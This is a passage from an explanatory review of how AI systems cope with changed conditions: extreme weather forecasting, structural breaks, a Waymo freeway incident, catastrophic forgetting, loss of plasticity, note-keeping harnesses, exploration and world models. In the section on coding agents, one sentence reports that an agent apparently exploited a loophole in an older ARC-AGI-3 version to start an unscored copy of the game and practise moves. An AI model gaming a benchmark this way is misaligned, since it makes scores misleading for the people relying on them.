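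The versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. But the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms. The versions trained without strong cyclones in just one ocean could still forecast them there with some skill, which they must have learned from strong storms elsewhere.

A follow-up by Sun and colleagues on the 2024 floods in Dubai came to a similar conclusion. The model GraphCast forecast the rainfall eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the region's highest in the training data. Sun and colleagues attributed the successful forecast to comparable or stronger storms in the training data from other regions, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models still outperform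 AI models on record-breaking extremes.

This is the mildest of the five kinds of change, in which the inputs are new but the rules stay the same. A Category 5 cyclone obeys the same physics as a Category 2. The failure resembles that of the orbit model, which predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly without learning gravity. A physics-based model has the equations built in, so it can in principle apply them to a storm of any strength.

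More training data is the only fix with good evidence so far, and the added data must include storms of comparable strength, whatever region they come from. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, suggest making such storms artificially. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a much lower central pressure. Synthetic storms could fill gaps in the training data, but they would be only as realistic as the model that produced them.

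Newer models do well on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two operational AI models improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger relative margin near cyclones than across the globe. However, the strongest storms were not removed from their training data, so this does not overturn the 2025 result.

### Forecasts across a structural break

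In economics, a structural break is a lasting change in how a series of figures behaves. Forecasters used to fit a separate model to each series. Newer models such as Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT pretrain on many series, then forecast an unfamiliar one from its recent history without updating their weights. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three such models each had a lower overall error on a large benchmark than every conventional model tested. That is strong evidence for pretraining in general, but a model can have a low average error over many series and still forecast poorly at a break.

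A researcher testing a forecaster across a break has to measure its error separately before the break, just after it and later on. Suppose an hourly electricity price averages €40 and then jumps to an average of €100. Twenty hours later, a model with the last 200 hours in its context has 180 old prices and 20 new ones. A model that averages them all forecasts €46, while one that detects the break and ignores the older prices forecasts about €100. Both models have the same data, and their weights are frozen. They differ only in whether they have learned to discard evidence.

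*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on economic indicators. These models matched or beat classical models in stable periods, but their forecasts got worse during rapid shocks. Classical models also struggle with shocks, so this does not show that pretraining is useless when the rules change.

A jump in the average price is a changed parameter, while a new way of setting prices may be a new kind of rule. People's reactions to a new policy can change the rules again, as in the Lucas critique. The past values of a single series may not show which kind of change has happened. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether pretrained forecasters can predict a series when someone sets related variables to values they have not had before. A model can do this reliably only if it captures which variables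 affect which. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) found that a recent pretrained forecaster recovered these links only imperfectly, and that fine-tuning on data from the relevant field helped.

The usual response is to retrain the model. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning consistently improved pretrained forecasters on a range of datasets, but they did not focus on breaks. Fine-tuning on a new regime requires data from it, and there is hardly any in the first hours after a jump, when errors are largest. During that period, a forecaster has to rely on what it learned about earlier breaks or on news of what has changed.

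### A closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). One car also tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

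Waymo's overall safety record is very good. According to the company's own analysis, which Fortune also reported, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. A crash rate over millions of miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it can be excellent even if the cars handle some rare situations badly. One incident without injuries is also little reason to think that the cars are more dangerous than people overall.

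The closure is closest to a changed goal. The steering and brakes worked as usual and the road still led to the same place, but driving on it was now forbidden. Closures are common, and the cars' training presumably included many of them, so the cars may just have failed to recognise a familiar situation in an unfamiliar layout.

An alarm based on surprising outcomes would be a poor safeguard here, because it goes off only after something unexpected has happened. Cones, signs and police cars mark a closure in advance, and a car needs to act on them before it enters. The immediate remedy was for the state and the company to take the cars off freeways, rather than more data or retraining. The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls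 On The Same Day* (2026).

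## Must a system keep changing its weights after release?

A system that has noticed a change must store what it learns about the new rules. It can store this in its weights, by training during use, or outside them, in its context, notes and saved programs. Some researchers think only updating the weights will be enough in the long run.

### A world too big to learn in advance

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent acting in it. However long an agent trains, it can't store the best response to every situation. It has to approximate, and an approximation that works well this month may work badly next month, when the agent faces different situations. The agent should therefore keep adjusting its approximation to its current situation, a strategy known as tracking, rather than settle on a final solution.

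The argument for continued learning applies even if the rules never change. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two agents in the same unchanging environment. An agent with unlimited capacity would gradually learn the fixed quantity that governs everything it observes. An agent with little capacity does better to keep learning about its latest observations, so what it needs to know keeps changing. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes building test environments in which the best possible agent of limited size would never stop taking in and forgetting information. This is a goal for test design, and it doesn't show that the environments where people use AI are like this.

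### Tracking when nothing changes

In 2007 Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, gave an example in which tracking beats every method that settles on one answer. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes it in detail. An agent wanders at random among 20 positions, ten black ones in a row and ten white ones in a row. At each step it either moves to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour of its own. It has to predict the colour it would see, and it has only one weight, w:

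y = 1 / (1 + e^−w)

w ← w + α · (s − y)

Here y is the predicted probability of black, s is 1 if the agent sees black and 0 if it sees white, and the step size α sets how much each look changes the weight.

The best fixed weight is zero, which always gives black a probability of 0.5 and has an average log loss of 0.69. A tracking agent that starts from the same weight, with a step size of α = 4, raises its prediction to 0.88 after seeing black once and 0.92 after seeing it twice. Seeing white then lowers the prediction to 0.23. Because the agent moves slowly, the last colour it saw is usually a good guide to the next. With the best step size, the tracking agent's average loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps and 0.45 when it looked on only 20%.

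Tracking also beat fixed weights at Go on a five-by-five board. One program learned from 250,000 games against itself and then played with fixed weights. The other started each game untrained and updated its weights by playing 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. The tracking program won 62.5% of the games when both programs used the simplest description of the board and 86.5% when they used the most detailed one, with less than half the computing time.

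These experiments are good evidence for adapting to the current situation, but much weaker evidence for doing so by changing weights. The agent in the colour experiment had no memory except w, so it could store the last colour only by changing w. A frozen network with the last few observations in its context could probably do as well. The Go program's practice games resemble the reasoning that today's models do before they answer. Through tracking, the colour agent learned to predict more of what it had just seen, but it never learned that there were two regions, so it adapted without structural revision.

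However, the agent could learn how fast to track. Koop let it tune its own step size from experience, starting from values between 0.1 and 10. Every run ended with a step size between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range where fixed step sizes had worked best.

### Sutton and Javed's plan

Sutton uses this idea in his current design for an intelligent agent. In *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns continually, and every weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. In July 2026 he and Javed announced a company, Oak Lab, to pursue this approach. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said the term "continual learning" should be unnecessary: "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase." In his announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*, he called current deep-learning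 methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying old data. The company hopes to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

After interviewing Sutton in 2025, Dwarkesh Patel summarised his case against large language models in *Richard Sutton*, which is that they can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for an architecture that can. The claim that they can't learn on the job is now harder to defend. By November 2026 the best frozen models, with the help of notes, were improving at a board game over ten playthroughs almost as much as people did. But ten games is very little experience, and Sutton is thinking of agents that would learn throughout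 their existence.

Sutton's alternative is also still a plan. In a July 2026 talk, he conceded that he could not yet build the full architecture and said that artificial general intelligence might be five, ten or even 20 years away, according to Hu Hanyan's Chinese article *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026).

### Why new training damages old knowledge

When a network trains on something new, it may get much worse at what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts how many squares a press will move the piece:

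prediction = w₁ + w₂ · i

where i is 1 on icy boards and 0 on ordinary ones. A press moves the piece one square on ordinary boards, and the model has learned this with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Now it trains only on icy boards, where a press moves the piece three squares. Both weights affect the prediction on ice, so gradient descent raises both. The table uses a step size of 0.25.

| Training steps on ice | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction on ice (correct: 3) | Prediction on ordinary boards (correct: 1) |
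|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The model ends up right about ice and wrong about ordinary boards. In a linear model like this one, each training step changes an old prediction by

η · (target − prediction on the new example) · (x_new · x_old)

where η is the step size and the product x_new · x_old measures how much the two inputs rely on the same weights. For the first step this is 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. A deep network behaves in approximately the same way for small steps, with each x replaced by a list of how sensitive the output is to each weight.

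The model had enough capacity for both kinds of board, since w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have been right on both. Gradient descent missed this solution because the icy examples contain no information about ordinary boards. If the two kinds of board used separate weights, training on one could neither harm nor help performance on the other. A model therefore needs some shared weights to apply what it learns in one setting to another.

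Mixing old examples into the new training would lead to the right weights, but this is expensive for a large model. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) says that when developers have a substantial amount of new data to add, they most often throw the old network away and start again with a fresh one, which learns from everything at once. With a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that information in the world doesn't arrive in neat batches with clear boundaries between them.

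After the rules change, some forgetting is desirable. If every board has iced over for good, the old prediction is useless. But the ordinary boards may come back, and in a large network the same weights also affect many things unrelated to ice.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough may also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and tested it on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did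 little better than a linear network, which can't build up features in layers, and some did worse.

In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance still collapsed after rising for about three million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Prolonged training itself therefore caused at least part of the decline.

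Many units in the failing networks had died, meaning they produced zero for every input. A dead unit gets no training signal, so ordinary training cannot easily revive it. Up to a quarter of the units died over a long series of tasks with handwritten digits. With Adam, a popular training algorithm, about 60% died.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few units that contribute little. Each training step goes as follows.

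1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Update a running score of how much each unit contributes, u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|, where h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights on its outgoing connections.
3. Exempt recently replaced units, which need time to become useful.
4. In each layer, add a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter passes one, pick the unit with the lowest score and subtract one from the counter.
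5. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

The new unit has no effect on predictions until training changes its outgoing weights, which start at zero. In one network, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

Continual backpropagation kept the networks learning for as long as the photograph experiment lasted. It also worked when a network had to learn 100 kinds of object, five at a time. With standard training, the network's final accuracy was 5% below that of a network retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation eliminated this difference.

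Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component, but their own results don't fully support this. In the photograph experiment, networks also kept learning under L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights that involves no randomness, though it worked less well on the digits. They tested no large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much, and in the digit experiment larger networks lost less plasticity. It's hard to say how soon a deployed model would lose plasticity. At one new task a week, it would take 38 years to reach the 2,000th, but a model that learned from all its users might get there in a day.

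The experiments provide little evidence about forgetting. They measured how well a network learned each new pair of objects, not whether it remembered the old pairs, and in the test with 100 kinds of object, the networks kept training on the earlier ones. Sequoia Capital nonetheless credits Sutton with the view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That may be true, since replacing only little-used units should limit forgetting, but these experiments didn't demonstrate a cure.

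### Changing a large model a little at a time

For large models, much of the work has gone into updates that leave most of the network alone. A low-rank update keeps the original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of that number. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues found that language models trained this way on code and mathematics forgot less than models with all their weights retrained, but also learned less.

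A sparse update changes only a few selected weights. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large internal table of memory entries, and updated only the entries that new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. Learning the new facts lowered the model's score on a set of older questions by 11%, compared with 71% for low-rank updates and 89% when every weight could change. This fits the formula for forgetting, because old and new knowledge shared fewer weights with the sparse update.

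Test-time training discards its weight update after each puzzle, which avoids lasting damage but means the model keeps nothing for the next one. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the coloured-grid puzzles of the original ARC test. For each puzzle, they held out one worked example as a practice question, created more practice questions by rotating and reflecting the grids, and trained a low-rank update on them before the model answered. A model with eight billion weights solved 53% of a public set of puzzles. The method shows that changing weights can help a model infer a rule from a few examples.

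A model can also write its own training material. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model on notes it had written about a passage. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that helped the model answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as updates accumulated, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

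The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Also in 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When both reached the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning had caused less forgetting. They found that forgetting depended largely on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives occasionally, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's original behavior. This is a drawback if the rules have changed so much that the model never proposes the right answer, because then there is nothing to reward.

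These five studies used models with no more than about eight billion weights, so it is unclear how well the methods work in the largest models. No leading lab appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as people use it. The publication Transformer described the continual-learning models in research as nowhere near the scale of a consumer product. Narrower products have gone further. In September 2025 the company Cursor said that it uses programmers' decisions to accept or reject code suggestions to train the model that makes them, and that it releases new versions throughout the day. Biderman and Lin have since founded a start-up, Engram, which plans to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They want the model to know a company as well as an employee of several years does.

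### Changing everything except the weights

The argument against needing to change weights after release is that a frozen model can be one part of a system that learns. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system with four parts that the model can edit during play: its instructions, a memory of facts and possible rules, a library of small programs, and a set of helpers for particular subtasks. Each memory entry has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule the model has confirmed repeatedly). At intervals, and whenever the model finishes a level or loses, a model called separately rereads the raw record of play and corrects all four parts.

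With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this system scored 20.54% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Another harness, Hermes, scored 8.25% with the same model. Newer models have since done far better, but the comparison is still informative because both systems used the same weights. They differed most in what they saved. In Karten's system, 62% of the actions came from saved programs. Hermes also wrote useful programs, such as route finders, but rarely saved them and often wrote them again.

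Karten also reports that the new system cost $774 and Hermes cost $5,674. This comparison is less fair, because the new system stopped once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Late wins earn almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3, so the different limits probably affected the costs more than the scores. Misleading evidence can also corrupt what the new system has learned, a weakness it shares with continual training.

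One way to guard against this is to test a lesson before keeping it. In *EvoEmpirBench*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write down a lesson after each game and replay the game with the lesson in its instructions. The lesson went into permanent memory only if the model then passed the level with a higher score. On 90 mazes, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 73.3% to 78.9%, or five more mazes. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more, from 45.6% to 64.4%. These models are old, and one replay is a weak test in mazes with moving monsters, where a useless lesson might pass by luck.

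Periodic retraining can handle many of the remaining changes. Leading developers now release new models every few months, and each can be trained on what has happened since the last. But a general model's next version won't contain one company's private procedures, and it will arrive too late for a rule that changed this morning. A frozen model has to get that information from its notes.

### What notes can't hold

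The two routes have different strengths.

| | Updating the weights | Using contexts, notes and saved code |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Large, but new knowledge can damage old | Almost unlimited storage, but the model can read only part of it at once |
| Cost | Training for every update, and separate weights for each user who needs their own | Reading the relevant notes again at every use |
| Persistence | Until later training overwrites it; hard to inspect or undo | Until someone deletes it; people can read and correct it |
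| New distinctions | Training can separate inputs that the model used to treat alike | The model needs a tool that turns the difference into an input it can read |

A frozen model that added 2,000 tokens of notes to its context each working day would take about two years to fill a context of a million tokens. After that, it would have to condense its notes or look things up, and it can only look up information it has first identified as relevant. Knowledge in the weights can influence an answer without that step. Frozen models therefore work best on a new game or a new project, and there is no evidence yet of how they perform after years in one job.

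The strongest reason in principle for changing the weights is that a model may need to make a distinction that its representation doesn't capture. Suppose a button works differently on two tiles of nearly identical green, and the model encodes both shades in the same way. Dalla Riva's proof implies that no written note could then enable the model to tell the tiles apart. Further training could, given enough examples, even if nobody suspected that the shade mattered. A short program that reports the exact colour values as numbers would also work without changing the weights, but only if the model tried checking them. Physical skills may be harder to store outside the network. A robot that has only ever walked on one kind of floor would get little help from a note about friction, whereas one that had practised on many floors might adapt with its weights frozen.

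A system may do better with both long-term and short-term memory than with either alone. Koop reports that Silver tested three versions of his program on a larger Go board, against an established program at its weakest setting. The version with only long-term weights, learned before the match, won 5% of its games. The version with only short-term weights, learned afresh from simulated play during each game, won 18%, and the version with both won 32%. The long-term weights stayed fixed during play, so the best version was as similar to a frozen model with useful notes as to an agent that never stops learning.

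## What might be needed besides continued learning?

A system's memory, whether in weights or in notes, can hold only what the system has found out. If it never tries the right action, it won't get the evidence it needs, and even with that evidence it may fail to form a plan. Researchers have proposed three additions to help: deliberate exploration, programs that model the environment's rules, and an architecture by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that combines prediction with planning. The usual reply is that large models acquire these abilities in training, without a dedicated component.

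### Which button to press next

Deliberate exploration means choosing actions for what they reveal. The standard way to value an action for this purpose is its expected information gain:

gain(a) = H(s′ | s, a, C) − Σ_θ P(θ | C) · H(s′ | s, a, θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. As before, C is the records so far and θ is a possible setting of the rules. The first term is the player's uncertainty about what the action will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the player knew the rules, which comes purely from chance. The difference is how much the result is expected to reduce the player's uncertainty about the rules.

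Suppose a player of the four-button game knows that "up" and "down" work normally, but thinks "left" and "right" are equally likely to be normal or swapped. One press in ten misfires, as before.

| Press | Usual result if normal | Usual result if swapped | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" in open space | Moves up | Moves up | 0 bits |
| "Left" in open space | Moves left | Moves right | 0.73 bits |
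| "Left" with walls on both sides | Stays put | Stays put | 0 bits |

The result of pressing "up" has 0.63 bits of uncertainty, but all of it comes from misfires. A player that looked for surprising results instead of informative ones might keep pressing it. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) applies the same principle of choosing informative actions to physical environments. Its agent learns a set of probing movements and picks those whose results best distinguish between the possible values of a hidden property.

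The formula has a serious weakness when the rules are of a new kind, because it counts only rules the player already considers possible. A player who is certain that a button's effect never depends on earlier presses expects to learn nothing from pressing "up" again after "left", although that press could reveal the mistake. An explorer therefore needs to keep some probability for rules it hasn't thought of, or to retest what it believes it knows.

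### Collecting data or receiving it

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if an agent collects its own training data. The agents used DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model and trains the agent's choices inside it. On 31 simulated tasks, such as walking and handling objects, an "active" agent gathered its own experience. A "tandem" agent received the same training data in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights, but it often did much worse.

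Chen and colleagues' explanation is that an agent training inside a world model learns to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts a reward somewhere, an active agent goes there, finds no reward and corrects the model. An agent with fixed data never discovers the error. Only the active agent solved a simple maze, and its data covered the places along its final route a median of 650 times. Another agent trained on all of the same data, but that data covered the places along this second agent's final route a median of 55 times.

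Agents recovered most of the lost performance by collecting a little data themselves. An agent that could collect new data whenever its world model did unusually badly on its own runs roughly matched the active agent, with self-collected data equal to only 5.7% of the dataset on average. Agents also did well on many tasks with fixed data from another agent that had explored widely, though on hard tasks data from a mixture of exploration and goal-seeking worked better. So broad data can partly replace active collection, as we would expect from the scaling reply, but some agent has to explore to produce it.

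More data may hardly help if it is the wrong kind. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained video world models of a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Experts nearly always do the same thing in the same situation, so a model can predict the next frame of an expert's run while ignoring the action. Given a clumsy action, it may therefore still show the expert's success. Bateman and colleagues rewarded a data-collecting robot for actions that could be identified from their results, and for visiting states that the existing data covered poorly.

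The table shows how well three models predicted the robot and the block, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first test, a weak imitation of the expert controlled the robot. In the second, the robot pushed the block away from its goal.

| Training data | Weak imitator | Pushing away |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert and 500 active episodes | 0.344 | 0.165 |

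On the first test, 500 active episodes helped far more than a hundredfold increase in expert data. On the second, the model trained on the large expert dataset did better because it predicted the block's movement more accurately. Bateman and colleagues' headline figure, an 85-fold reduction in the data needed, applies only to predicting the robot's own movement when the weak imitator is in control.

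They also prove an upper limit on how much knowing the action can improve a model's predictions, and interpret it as a ceiling that the training data impose on any model. But the limit they prove depends on the states and actions used to evaluate the model, so it doesn't rule out a model that trains on narrow data and generalises to other actions.

Active collection also helps when the aim is to improve a robot's behaviour directly. *RECALL* (2026) found that new demonstrations starting where the robot was uncertain improved it more than an equal amount starting from the usual point.

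### How well language models explore

In *Failing to Explore* (2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues gave language models three search problems with a limited number of queries. In one, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve that had many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. They compared the models with a few lines of code that used 80% of the queries across the whole range, then searched around the best point found.

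With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the hills, 0.58 on a branching tree and 0.68 on a logic puzzle, out of a possible 1. The simple programs scored 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77. Models tended to settle on an early find and search near it. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved their results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help an ideal explorer.

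The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the people who wrote the simple programs also designed the traps. GPT-5 also ran without extended reasoning, though smaller models that did reason fell short too. The tendency to stay with what works has persisted. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) reports that agents more often reuse strategies that have worked, while people vary theirs more from one attempt to the next.

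*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) attributes poor exploration to pretraining, which rewards continuing the text confidently and never rewards gathering more information before committing. This is a good objection to scaling in the strict sense. Reinforcement learning can reward exploration, but only if the tasks require it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that many open models, including ones trained to complete tasks, did not explore unfamiliar environments reliably. Training that took exploration into account improved their exploration and their later task performance.

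The best evidence for the scaling reply is still ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people in these games, even though it had no separate exploration module. That would be hard to do unless most of its early moves were informative, although none of the games involves chance.

### Rules written as programs

The second proposal is to write the rules down as a computer program that can be run, tested and edited. In WorldCoder, a 2024 system, a language model writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. The system compares the predictions with its records, and the language model repairs the program when they don't match. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), WorldCoder needed less experience than reinforcement learning without a world model, and people can read its programs and reuse parts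 of them. By then it had worked only in grid worlds and simple text-based tasks.

One large program is hard to repair, because a change that fixes one rule may break another. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses hundreds of small programs, called experts. One might contain the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another the rule that pressing left on a platform moves the player two units left.

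1. Show a language model short stretches of recorded play and have it write small programs that would explain them.
2. Give each program a weight, and adjust the weights to make the recorded results as probable as possible.
3. Delete programs with very low weights.
4. Play, add the new records, and repeat.

The combined prediction multiplies the experts' probabilities together:

p(next) ∝ Π_i p_i(next)^(w_i)

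where p_i is the prediction of expert i and w_i is its weight. An expert with nothing to contribute gives every result the same probability, so it has no effect.

This makes it possible to add an exception without rewriting the old rule. Suppose one expert for the four-button game gives a probability of 0.9 to "up" moving the piece up. The player then finds that "up" moves the piece left when pressed after "left". A second expert gives this result a probability of 0.9, but only when "up" follows "left". If both experts have a weight of 1, moving up and moving left each get a probability of 0.48 in that situation. If the second expert's weight rises to 2, the probability of moving left becomes 0.96, while predictions for all other presses stay the same.

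Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. In Pong, which is played to 21 points, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns the first 100 points by collecting a key. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not build a world model.

| Agent | Experience | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
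| PoE-World | Under 1,000 frames of demonstration, up to 3,000 steps of play | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | The same | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 steps of play | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million steps of play | +17.0 | 0 |

PPO needed over a million steps to overtake PoE-World at Pong. PoE-World also collected the key in a rearranged version with more enemies and ladders, without a new demonstration. This efficiency is impressive, but PoE-World still loses badly at Pong, and its planner reached the key in only five of nine tries. Unlike PPO, it also had help from the demonstration, a language model's prior knowledge and a program that turned each picture into a list of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust that program by hand for each game.

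The experiment did not include a neural world model for comparison. The paper only points out that one such model, Diamond, still generated scenes of players walking through walls after almost 100 hours of observations. So the experiment shows that programs can be learned from very little experience, but not how much more a neural world model would have needed.

### When a model writes the program anyway

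General coding agents can now do most of this by themselves. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's coding agent empty templates for a world model and a planner, plus programs that replayed past moves and reported every wrong prediction. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. An older version of the test had a loophole that one agent apparently used to start a second copy of the game. This copy would have let it try moves without being scored, giving it a perfect world model without any learning.

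Two months later, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared four versions of the agent to separate the parts of the design. The first only had to keep a written description of the rules. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth also had to check it against every recorded picture. All four could run Python at any time. The scores are percentages.

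| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Simplified | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The fully checked version always did best, but a better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the checks did. Requiring a program without checks made GPT-5.5 perform slightly worse. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0. The checked version scored 98.8 but used more than three times the computing resources by Rodionov's measure. Each figure comes from a single run through the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games were public, so they may have been in its training data.

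These results weaken the case for building a special program-writing system around a strong model. They don't show that programs are unnecessary, because the text version could write throwaway code. Astra also wrote its own programs and symbolic notes during play. Scaling, in the loose sense, seems to have produced networks that use explicit rules when these are useful. This may combine the strengths of both approaches, since a frozen model can replace a line of code far more easily than it could change its weights.

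A program that passes the checks by reproducing every past move may still be wrong about the next one. Exact replay also works only if the same action always has the same result. If buttons sometimes misfired, no program could predict every picture, and the system would need probabilities, as in PoE-World.

### Predicting what matters in a picture

LeCun doubts that predicting words or pixels is the right foundation. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, as ABC News reported in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). According to the survey *World Models* (2026) by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, he proposed in 2022 that a world model should be a central part of an intelligent system. The model would fill in what the system can't see and predict the results of imagined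 actions.

His method for training it is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts pixels has to spend capacity on details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a representation of the missing part of the picture, which can leave such details out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on over a million hours of video with the objective

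loss = ‖ P(E(x), m) − Ē(y) ‖₁

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with some patches hidden. The encoder E turns the visible patches into a representation, and m marks where the hidden patches are. The predictor P then predicts the representation of the hidden patches. The double bars add up the absolute errors over the hidden patches only.

The system could reduce its error by giving every video the same representation, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, a second encoder, Ē, produces the representations to be predicted. Ē's weights are a slow moving average of E's weights and are not trained directly to reduce the error.

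Watching videos doesn't teach the model what a robot's commands do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, with the arm's position and movements as additional inputs. The robot plans by comparing the predicted future with a picture of the goal:

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ predicted representation after a₁, …, a_T − representation of the goal ‖₁

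The planner searches for actions much like the one in the grid experiments, and plans again after each move. In one test, it tried 800 actions in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per move.

### Robot arms in two new labs

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that goes from pictures to actions without a planner. The table shows average success rates, with ten attempts per task in each lab.

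| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
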